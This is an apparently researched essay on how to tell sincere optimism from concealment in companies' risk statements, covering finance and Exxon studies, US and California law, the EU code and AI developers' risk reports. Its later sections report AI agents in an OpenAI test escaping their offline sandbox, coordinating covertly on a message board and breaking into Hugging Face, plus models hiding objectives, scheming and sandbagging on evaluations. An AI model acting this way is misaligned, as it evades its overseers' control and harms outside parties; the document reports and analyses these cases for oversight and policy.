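Outsiders can't observe a belief directly, but sincere optimism and concealment should leave different traces.

| Test | Sincere optimism | Concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Compare private documents with public statements | Both are equally reassuring | The private documents are more worried |
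| See where people put their own money | They bet on the stated belief | They avoid betting on it, or bet against it |
| Compare internal estimates with outcomes | Most are too low | They err in both directions |

The last column assumes that the company privately judges the risk well. A company that both underestimates a risk and conceals part of it would show mixed results. Each test has other weaknesses, which two well-known studies illustrate.

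### Wall Street's own houses

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and sold them to investors, a practice called securitisation. House prices in 20 large American metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30 percent. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) asked whether people who worked in securitisation had seen the crash coming and protected their own money.

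They took 400 mid-level securitisation managers from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in 2006. For comparison, they chose 400 stock analysts who didn't cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who didn't specialise in property. They used public records to trace the homes each person owned between 2000 and 2010. Managers who foresaw a crash might have sold homes before it, or at least avoided buying more. The table shows how often homeowners in each group bought a second home or moved to a more expensive one.

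| Purchases per 100 homeowners | Securitisation managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The managers bought more in all three years, but after adjustment for age and existing second homes, only the 2005 gap with the analysts is statistically significant. In 2005 the managers sold only 2.4 homes per 100 owners without buying a replacement, compared with 4.4 for the analysts and 6.0 for the lawyers. Managers at firms that sold the securities did worse with their own homes than managers at firms that bought them.

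The managers' incomes had risen a lot, which could explain some of the buying. But if they had expected the good years to end, they should have bought cheaper homes relative to their incomes, and Cheng and colleagues found little sign of this.

Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) calls the study's premise "somewhat flimsy", because people betting against housing also bought big homes. Purchases by a few rich pessimists don't explain why the managers bought more than the analysts. But people buy houses to live in, so a single purchase is weak evidence of what the buyer expects house prices to do.

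The managers could also have protected themselves in ways that don't appear in property records, such as betting against the shares of homebuilders. The study is about house prices in general, not the risky mortgages that the managers packaged. Lawsuits have since turned up emails in which people who created mortgage securities derided them as garbage, but someone could think that about a particular security and still expect house prices to keep rising.

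The managers may have been sincere without being biased. Cheng and colleagues accept that someone who reasoned perfectly from the same information might have missed the bubble. The third test can't settle whether the managers were biased. Nearly everyone who was optimistic about house prices was wrong in the same direction, but they all missed the same crash, so a thousand of their bad forecasts are much weaker evidence of bias than a thousand independent errors would be.

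A similar test on other insiders had a different result. In *Anticipating the Financial Crisis*, Peydró, Akin and Marin (2016) studied insiders' sales of shares in their own American banks between January 2005 and March 2006, just before house prices peaked. Banks whose top five executives had sold more did worse in the crisis. A one-standard-deviation increase in those executives' sales was associated with a share return 7.33 percentage points lower between July 2007 and December 2008, and 13.33 points lower at banks with above-average exposure to property. Sales by middle-ranking officers and independent directors had no significant relationship with later returns.

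The result held when Peydró and colleagues allowed for pay and excluded sales connected with stock options, which addresses the concern that executives at fast-growing banks may have had more shares to sell. They conclude that the executives understood the risks their banks were taking.

Both studies could be right, because they looked at people of different rank and tested different kinds of knowledge. Executives needed good resolution, but not good calibration, to sell shares in the right banks. They could have told riskier banks from safer ones while greatly underestimating the overall danger because they didn't expect a national crash.

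### What Exxon's scientists projected

The oil company Exxon, now ExxonMobil, is a better example of concealment. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications by the company's staff. Seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five scientific papers from 1985 to 2003 contained usable forecasts of global temperature. Supran and his co-authors compared the 16 projections in them with the temperatures that followed.

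Between 63 and 83 percent of the company's projections were statistically consistent with the actual warming, depending on the counting method. On average, the company's scientists projected 0.20°C of warming per decade, while independent scientists around the same time projected 0.19°C. The company's scientists also expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000, give or take five years, which was about right.

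Of the company's six projections that missed, four showed too little warming and two showed too much. That split isn't lopsided, because if errors in each direction were equally likely, at least four of six would be too low about a third of the time. After a correction for the amount of greenhouse gas that actually entered the atmosphere, all the sets of projections that missed showed too much warming. The company's scientists made good forecasts even though their employer had an enormous stake in the answer. The academics who worked with them on many of the models may have helped.

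The company's leaders sounded far less certain in public. In 2015 the chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because the models weren't good enough. According to the company's own 1982 projection, the difference would be about 1.3°C of warming. An internal memo from 1988 had recommended that the company "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect.

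This is strong evidence that Exxon's public statements contradicted what its experts knew, but it doesn't prove what Tillerson believed. The internal memos with projections were 30 years old by then, and an executive can sincerely distrust the company's scientists. The company still lied by Hormio's standard, unless it had a coherent reason to set their work aside. Several of the projections also appeared in published papers, so Exxon didn't keep all its science secret.

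Two of the study's three authors have given expert input to lawsuits against fossil fuel companies. Their involvement is a reason to check which public statements they chose to quote, but it doesn't affect the temperature record. *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*, a news report on the study, includes the defence that ExxonMobil's understanding "has developed along with that of the broader scientific community". That may well be true, but the criticism in the study is that the company told the public something else.

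Independent scientists had made their own forecasts, so outsiders could check Exxon's private ones. Outsiders seldom have comparable estimates for an unreleased AI model, so they would find it harder to notice if its developer concealed what it knew.

### Which remedies work on which problem

In the example with a true risk of 20 percent, a perfectly enforced penalty for lying would make the company publish the 10 percent it believes instead of 5 percent. A regulator with a 15 percent limit would approve the model either way. Whistleblower protection has the same limitation when everyone at the company is too optimistic, because no employee has a more accurate estimate to reveal. It can still help when the executives are sincere but the engineers disagree with them.

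An outside estimate can correct for both sincere optimism and concealment, since it doesn't depend on what the company believes or says. A required test with a public result can do the same. But outsiders may be misled too if they see only evidence the company has selected, and a company can run a required test badly. A regulator who doesn't know whether a company is sincere should therefore put more weight on getting the evidence than on punishing false statements.

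### When it pays not to know

Rules against concealment can also discourage companies from finding out about risks. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models companies that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. If the law requires them to publish what they learn, the public can make better use of that information, but companies gather less of it.

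Suppose a company will earn $10 million from an untested product. A test costs $1 million and is equally likely to give a good or a bad result. The company would earn $15 million with a good result and $6 million with a published bad one. If it has to publish the result either way, it can expect to earn $10.5 million, or $9.5 million after paying for the test. That is less than the $10 million it would earn without testing, so it doesn't test.

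Now suppose companies are allowed to keep bad results secret. Customers become slightly suspicious of every company that publishes nothing, so a silent company earns $9 million. A company that tests earns $15 million if the result is good and $9 million if it is bad, an average of $12 million, or $11 million after the cost of the test. That is more than the $9 million it would earn without testing, so it runs the test. The public hears about good results but not bad ones, which may be better or worse than hearing nothing.

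The company in this example avoids the test because a bad result would lose it customers, even though nobody would fine it. Fines for knowingly selling a dangerous product would give it another reason not to test. Avoiding the test matters more if a bad result would have led the company to fix the product, a possibility the example leaves out.

Polinsky and Shavell find an exception under strict liability, where disclosure rules make no difference to how much a company tests. Customers who expect full compensation don't need to worry about test results, and a company that has to pay for harm wants to know how much harm to expect. Ramakrishnan's concern that liability discourages investigation is stronger under negligence, where a company's own findings can help prove that it was careless. Under strict liability, those findings could still help a victim prove what caused the harm. The exception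 also fails if the company can't pay or doesn't expect a lawsuit.

A regulator could instead require the tests themselves, but it may not know which ones to require. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of bicycle makers, who must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. An AI developer could similarly pass every required test and avoid the one whose result it feared. The regulator could ask which other tests the developer had considered and why it hadn't run them, though some developers might respond by not writing such ideas down.

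### Testing AI companies

Outsiders can run parts of all three tests on AI companies with public evidence, but the results will be hard to interpret.

Most internal documents are private, so outsiders mainly have to compare what a company says at one time with what it discloses later. For example, Anthropic said in August 2026 that its models wouldn't need a pause, about two weeks before disclosing that it had paused some training. The two statements might be compatible, since the first depended on the safeguards being in place. Internal messages from that month would show how worried its staff were.

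Tests of where people put their money are easier at listed companies, such as Google's parent Alphabet, because executives must report trades in their company's shares. But a share sale reflects what the seller expects to happen to the company's value, which may not fall if an AI system harms strangers and the company doesn't have to pay. The test fails completely for the worst risks, such as human extinction, because nobody could collect on the bet. Employees who give up valuable shares to leave over safety provide better evidence, though people often have several reasons for leaving a job.

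The third test needs numerical forecasts and outcomes to compare them with, so outsiders can't apply it to a company that only calls each risk "low". Suppose a company published 12 estimates of how often its models would break particular rules during their first six months in use. If its errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, ten or more of the 12 estimates would be too low only about 2 percent of the time. If ten were too low, outsiders would know that the company had understated its risks, but they would need its internal estimates to tell whether it had believed the published ones.

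## What the law does with mistaken and misleading statements about AI risk

American law doesn't generally punish a company just for being wrong about a risk. What else a plaintiff has to prove depends on which law applies. Investors sue under securities law, and state attorneys general sue under consumer-protection law. Since January 2026, California has also had a rule specifically for statements about catastrophic AI risks.

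Suppose three AI companies each release a model and publish the same sentence about it: "We judge the risk of serious misuse to be low." Criminals then use all three models to do enormous damage. The first company had tested its model thoroughly and sincerely believed the risk was 1 percent, when it was really 10 percent. The second also believed 1 percent, but had carelessly not run any tests for misuse. The third had privately estimated 10 percent and concealed it.

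### Opinions in a share offering

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public first files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought the shares sue if the filing contained "an untrue statement of material fact" (quoted in Gibson Dunn, 2015) or left out a fact that readers needed to avoid being misled. According to Robbins Geller's *The Supreme Court rules on securities issuers’ liability for misleading statements*, the Court has long described the company's liability as strict, so a company that checked its facts carefully may still have to pay.

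But "low" is a judgment, and Section 11 treats judgments differently from facts. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing-home residents, told investors it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers.

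In *Omnicare*, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. As Debevoise's *In Omnicare, the Supreme Court Clarifies When Statements of Opinion Are Actionable* (2015) explains, a company can still be liable if it didn't believe the opinion, or if it left out a material fact about its basis for the opinion and so misled a reasonable reader. A statement of opinion can also contain a factual claim. If a company writes that it judges the risk low because outside testers couldn't get past its safeguards, but they did, the claim about the testers is false whatever the company thinks of the risk.

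The concealing company is liable because it didn't believe its statement. The careless company did believe it, but the Court's example suggests that it would be liable too. In that example, a company says it believes its conduct is lawful. Investors will assume that it has asked a lawyer, so the statement may mislead them if it hasn't. Similarly, investors who read that an AI company judges the risk of misuse to be low will probably assume that somebody tested for misuse.

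A company that states a sincere but optimistic opinion is probably not liable, because investors don't expect every fact to support a company's opinion. In the Court's example, a company needn't mention that one junior lawyer had doubts, but it might mislead investors if it didn't disclose that it had rejected its lawyers' advice. If an AI company's safety team put a risk at 20 percent and its executives then put it at 5 percent, the company looks more like the one that rejected its lawyers' advice. A court could reach that conclusion without deciding what the company as a whole believed.

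Even a successful suit compensates only investors. If someone buys a share in the offering for $100 and it is worth $80 when they sue, they can recover up to $20. A hospital that criminals attacked with the company's model would get nothing from this suit and would have to sue separately under tort law.

### Fraud and forecasts

Once shares are trading, most suits over misleading statements rely on the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which bans securities fraud. Plaintiffs have to prove scienter, an intent to deceive. Appeals courts also accept recklessness, but they usually define it as something much worse than ordinary carelessness, such as ignoring an obvious danger of misleading people.

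In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the Supreme Court made scienter, or guilty intent, harder to allege. A judge must dismiss a complaint unless its facts suggest guilty intent at least as strongly as they suggest any innocent explanation. When a developer has misjudged AI risk, sincere optimism will nearly always be a plausible innocent explanation. Plaintiffs usually must pass this test before they can demand the company's internal documents, which might show what it really believed. The developer's private knowledge therefore also protects it in court, unless an employee leaks something or a regulator has already investigated.

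A developer that sincerely underestimates its model's risks isn't liable for fraud. A careless developer isn't either, unless a court decides that vouching for an untested model was reckless. A developer that conceals risks it knows about is liable if the plaintiffs can find the evidence.

Companies get further protection for statements about the future. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors can't win damages over certain forward-looking statements if the company accompanied them with meaningful warnings, or if the investors can't prove that the speaker actually knew they were false. Proving that the speaker was reckless isn't enough. The protection covers statements such as revenue forecasts and the assumptions behind them. "We expect misuse to remain too rare to affect our sales" might qualify, but "we monitor our models around the clock" wouldn't, because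 it describes the present.

Congress's protection for forecasts excludes initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the public. An AI company therefore has less protection for its forecasts when it first lists its shares than in later annual reports. It can still rely on a rule that judges had already developed, under which specific warnings can keep a forecast from being misleading.

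### Describing a past event as a possibility

A company can also mislead investors by warning that something could happen when it already has. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that improper access to user data could harm its business. The consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already obtained and misused the data of millions of users. Shareholders sued after the scandal broke in 2018 and the share price fell.

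Facebook argued that nobody reads a list of risks as a statement about the past. In 2023 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit disagreed and let much of the case proceed, even though Facebook's business might not yet have suffered when it published the warning. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal in November 2024 but dismissed it later that month without deciding the question. The Ninth Circuit's ruling therefore still binds federal courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. The Ninth Circuit ruled only on whether the shareholders' allegations were sufficient, and did not decide whether Facebook had committed fraud.

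An AI company would have the same problem if it told investors that its agents "could" break into other companies' systems after they had already done so. The statement would mislead investors even if the company's estimate of the future risk were perfect. This would be much easier to prove than that the company gave a probability it didn't believe, because a court can check whether the break-in happened before the statement.

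The company might not yet know about the break-in. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI didn't know for nearly a week. A company that described such an event as a mere possibility before it found out would have a good defence against a charge of fraud. It probably wouldn't have one under Section 11, because ignorance is no defence for the company that issued the shares.

### California's rule for catastrophic risk

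The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to risk statements whether or not anyone bought shares. According to Mayer Brown (2025), it bans developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks.

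Lawmakers weakened the ban before they passed it. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments exempted statements that were "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances" and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

To qualify for the exemption, a company must have made its statement in good faith, and the statement must have been reasonable. The sincere optimist qualifies if its tests reasonably supported its estimate. The careless company acted in good faith, but a court could easily find it unreasonable to vouch for a model without testing it. SB 53 is therefore tougher on carelessness than fraud law or the Illinois bill that OpenAI backed. But like negligence law, it does little about an error that all the leading developers share.

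The ban covers only some of what people mean by "serious misuse". A catastrophic risk has to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. A company that lied about how often thieves used its model to empty bank accounts might not violate SB 53. The maximum penalty of $1 million is also small for the companies most likely to face it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion, so the penalty would be less than 0.001% of it.

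SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the act didn't cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Under the act's incident-reporting rules, losing control of a model counts only if somebody is killed or injured. The act's ban on false statements doesn't require death or injury, so a developer could violate it by misleading the public about its control of dangerous models.

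OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the break-in it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The following month a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI might have violated the law with its latest releases, saying the company had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and hadn't done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If this is right, OpenAI omitted a statement rather than making a false one. SB 53 can cover such an omission because it also penalises large developers that don't follow their own frameworks.

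### Consumer protection and the suits of 2026

State consumer-protection laws are older and broader. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove that a statement was fraudulent under this law, the attorney general has to show that it was likely to deceive the public, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone. A company could therefore be liable for an optimistic statement it sincerely believed, though it is hard to show that a vague opinion was likely to deceive people.

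Assuming that the statement matters to its readers and the plaintiff can prove the facts, the three companies would probably fare as follows:

| Law | Sincere optimist | Careless optimist | Concealer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 11 (share offerings) | Not liable | Liable if readers would assume it had tested | Liable |
| Rule 10b-5 (securities fraud) | Not liable | Liable only if reckless | Liable |
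| SB 53, if the risk is catastrophic | Exempt | Liable | Liable |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Liable only if the statement was likely to deceive | Same test, but easier to meet | Liable |

The third company concealed its estimate, but it might not lose, because somebody has to prove what it believed and the word "low" makes that difficult. If its 10 percent estimate came out, it could reply that it considers 10 percent low. If it had published "about 1 percent", the contradiction would be obvious. These laws therefore give companies a reason to avoid publishing numbers, which outsiders need to check a company's record.

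The SEC's cases about exaggerated AI products show that a false claim about how a product works is easier to prove than a misjudged probability. In 2024 the investment adviser Delphia settled charges that it had claimed to use clients' data in its AI when it hadn't. In 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had told investors its voice system eliminated the need for people to take drive-through orders, when most orders still needed human help. In both cases the SEC only had to compare the company's claim with how its product worked.

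In October 2026, eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports Iowa's allegations that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to hurt themselves or others while pretending to be compassionate. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Much of the dispute concerns the product's behavior rather than OpenAI's estimates of its risks. But Iowa's attorney general also accused the company of "lying to Iowans", and to prove a lie the state would need to show that OpenAI knew its statements were false.

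Florida had already gone further with a ten-count suit that includes claims of fraudulent misrepresentation, negligence and strict liability against OpenAI, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Fraudulent misrepresentation traditionally requires that the speaker knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. Florida could still win on some of the other counts if a court decides that OpenAI was sincere.

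California's suit, filed on 16 November, comes closest to a dispute over a developer's assessment of its own models. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experiments with dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight. He alleges that in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, the company "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped.

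A company that ignored the signs might have known its assurances were false, while one that missed them could have made those assurances sincerely. California doesn't have to choose between these explanations under the Unfair Competition Law. If OpenAI promised constant oversight and didn't provide it, the promise was likely to deceive people either way. This part of the case resembles the cases against Delphia and Presto, because a court can compare the promise with the monitoring records.

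Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both counts cover the same period and use the same definition, the public figure left out about two-thirds of the incidents. If OpenAI found the other incidents later, or had published only the serious ones, the gap may not show concealment. Bonta complains that OpenAI has refused to provide details of all the incidents, and without them outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

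OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had worked constructively with the attorney general and published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

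The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, not SB 53. This helps California because the Unfair Competition Law, unlike SB 53, has no exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith. The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation, and violations can add up. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. California also wants the court to make OpenAI surrender any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. An order to change practices could make the testing safer even if OpenAI's managers never changed their minds about the risk.

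### Having to justify the judgment

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asks developers to explain their judgments as well as state them honestly. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of its most advanced models. In the report, the developer has to explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, including what safety margins it has allowed, and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

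OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the code. Signing is voluntary, but the code helps companies meet duties that are mandatory under the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under the code, a company would have to do more than write "we judge the risk of serious misuse to be low." It might also have to write that testers got past its safeguards twice in 200 attempts, that it had assumed real attackers would be no more skilled than its testers, and that it would reconsider if anyone published a reliable way around the safeguards. Without accusing anyone of dishonesty, an official could then point out that all the testers had worked in English, or ask why criminals should be no more skilled than the testers. In American law, by contrast, a flaw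 in the reasoning usually matters only if it helps show that the company was insincere or unreasonable, or misled people.

This makes the code better at dealing with sincere optimism, but only if the AI Office can find the flaws in a developer's reasoning. The developer still chooses much of the evidence, and an overconfident team can write a persuasive justification. The full reports go to the AI Office, so outside researchers who might spot a mistake may see only a summary.

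### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its registration statement for an initial public offering on 26 October 2026. The risk factors section takes up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

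Anthropic's risk reports have been calmer in tone. In a pilot report published in 2025, it called the risk that Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage "very low, but not completely negligible". This doesn't contradict the filing, because the earlier report was about one model and one kind of danger, while the filing covers AI in general, including rivals' models and ones that nobody has built yet. An investor would therefore struggle to use one document to prove the other false.

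Risk factors and risk reports also have different readers. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) directs people to the risk factors before they buy its shares. An investor mainly wants to know what could make the shares lose value. In a passage that Ortutay quotes, Anthropic warns that its models may develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, then lists the consequences as safety incidents, regulatory intervention and damage to its reputation and business. Harm to people outside the company affects the share price only if it also harms the company. A regulator reading a risk report wants to know how likely the harm is, even if the company would not be affected.

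The warnings that Nolan and Ortutay quote include no probabilities, although Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Anthropic writes that things "could" or "may" happen. Those words fit a 0.1 percent risk as well as a 50 percent risk, so nobody can check the warnings for calibration or resolution. Anthropic's risk reports contain some figures, such as how often a model misbehaved in a set of tests, but the company usually states its overall conclusion in words.

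The law encourages long lists of this kind. Investors can sue over a risk that a company left out, but they have little reason to sue over a listed risk that never materialised. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing. But a company selling shares also has a reason not to dwell on the worst possibilities. Mills calls the warnings the wildest in the history of IPOs, while Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and downplays the danger "quite a lot". They may both be right, since Anthropic can mention an alarming possibility without telling investors how likely it thinks that possibility is.

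A company writing a risk report is under pressure to give a low estimate, because it usually wants to release the model or keep using it. Averaging the report with the filing would not cancel out their biases, because the filing contains no estimate and its length reflects legal caution as much as danger.

Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning in the filing that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity to cover a catastrophe. Weil's plan to make developers carry insurance would have to account for that limit.

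Anthropic also reports that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It warns that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result", and its risk reports depend partly on those measurements. If a future report reaches the same reassuring conclusion as the last one, a regulator could ask whether the measurements are still reliable and, if they aren't, what evidence has replaced them.

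## How developers' assessments have compared with outside ones

A regulator deciding how far to trust a developer's risk report could compare the developer's earlier judgments with what happened or with independent outside judgments. For the comparison to be fair, the developer must have recorded its judgment before anyone knew the answer, and any outside assessor must have answered the same question about the same model.

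Few public cases meet all of these conditions. Many outside reviewers see only what the developer shows them, so their judgments aren't fully independent. Companies also make many of their most important judgments without writing them down, for example when they let a test continue. The cases below are the best available for three leading developers, and nearly all are from 2026.

### An argument that Gemini couldn't scheme

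Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that to do this, an AI would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have situational awareness, or an understanding of its own circumstances. The company concluded that Gemini had done too badly on its tests to have both abilities.

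Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months checking this argument with methods from safety engineering. DeepMind reasoned that human employees under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers found only a short paragraph supporting this reasoning and offered two counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital caused 45 minutes of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

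The Knight Capital loss and the CrowdStrike outage were both accidents, and neither involved stealth. If a mistake can do that much damage through ordinary channels, someone who meant harm presumably could too. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The reviewers had to set that threshold because DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm.

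The reviewers thought the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini was bad at the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. One reason was that DeepMind hadn't ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

The dispute is mostly about what risk estimate the evidence supports. The published case also left out some evidence, such as which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees would use the model and who would oversee them. DeepMind may have had this evidence without the reviewers knowing, since they had little contact with the company.

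Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind hadn't shown Gemini was safe, not that the model was dangerous. They couldn't tell whether the company had relied on the safety case when deciding to deploy Gemini or had written it as exploratory research. If it was research, they judged it by a standard it wasn't meant to meet.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, beginning with the pilot report on Claude Opus 4 (METR, 2025). These reviews allow a better comparison because METR usually sees some unpublished material and says whether it agrees with each main claim.

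In February 2026 Anthropic judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk of a catastrophe caused largely by misaligned actions of Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees. Anthropic had considered eight ways sabotage by the model could lead to disaster. METR fully agreed that five added little risk and mostly agreed about the other three.

METR was less impressed by the supporting argument. It was unsure about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests, partly because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR (2026) added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR's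 agreement suggests that Anthropic was right, but not that Anthropic had good enough grounds at the time, because it made its judgment without most of that evidence.

The same problem is clearer in a second review, which examined Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none thought so.

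METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains how Anthropic arrived at that result. Five of the 16 hadn't initially chosen the most reassuring answer. Anthropic asked those five what they meant, and four ended up in the reassuring category. The fifth never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted this as a no.

METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even friendly follow-ups can bias a survey if they go only to people who gave worrying answers. If some of the other 11 employees had misunderstood the question too, nobody would have found out.

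The most reassuring answer covered any probability below 50 percent, so 15 employees who each put the chance at 40 percent would have given the same answer as 15 who put it at 1 percent.

METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the report alone. It agreed because its own tests supported the conclusion and there were no public reports that the model had automated a key field of research. Anthropic's estimate was probably right but rested on weak evidence. The company had also made a small reporting error, which METR expected it to correct.

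One of Anthropic's mistakes probably made its model look more dangerous than it was. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, but faults in the method likely inflated the model's score. Anthropic told METR about this privately. The disclosure slightly reassured METR about the model, but also made it slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

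The two organisations differed more over Anthropic's next report, from August 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. They disagreed about how capable the models were, not about where the threshold should be.

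Outsiders can't easily judge who was right. METR says in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it.

An accurate assessment can also go out of date. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the August report covered events only up to 15 July, a delay that would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. In the report, a model that Anthropic hadn't released scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Claude Mythos 5.

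### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's decisions before its agents attacked Hugging Face can be compared with what happened. In the early summer of 2026, the company was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to stay offline and work separately, but they found ways to reach the internet and set up a message board.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June. OpenAI staff traced it to agents using the message board to move through the company's network, and decided the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, OpenAI opened a security investigation. It fixed the problems it found and resumed testing. The agents had a new message board by 8 July, and within days they broke into Hugging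 Face.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes a failure of internal reporting. In late May, one of the company's teams saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the July investigation didn't know about the board or understand how much the agents were communicating.

The staff who responded to the June alert did know about the board, so they probably underestimated the danger. They may instead have understood the danger and thought the test was worth it, in which case the issue was how much risk they would accept. The published accounts don't give their reasoning.

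OpenAI also held evidence that nobody had used. When it later searched records of its models' reasoning, it found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during a training run. Access to these records gave the company an advantage over every outsider, but they couldn't improve its estimate of the risk until somebody examined them.

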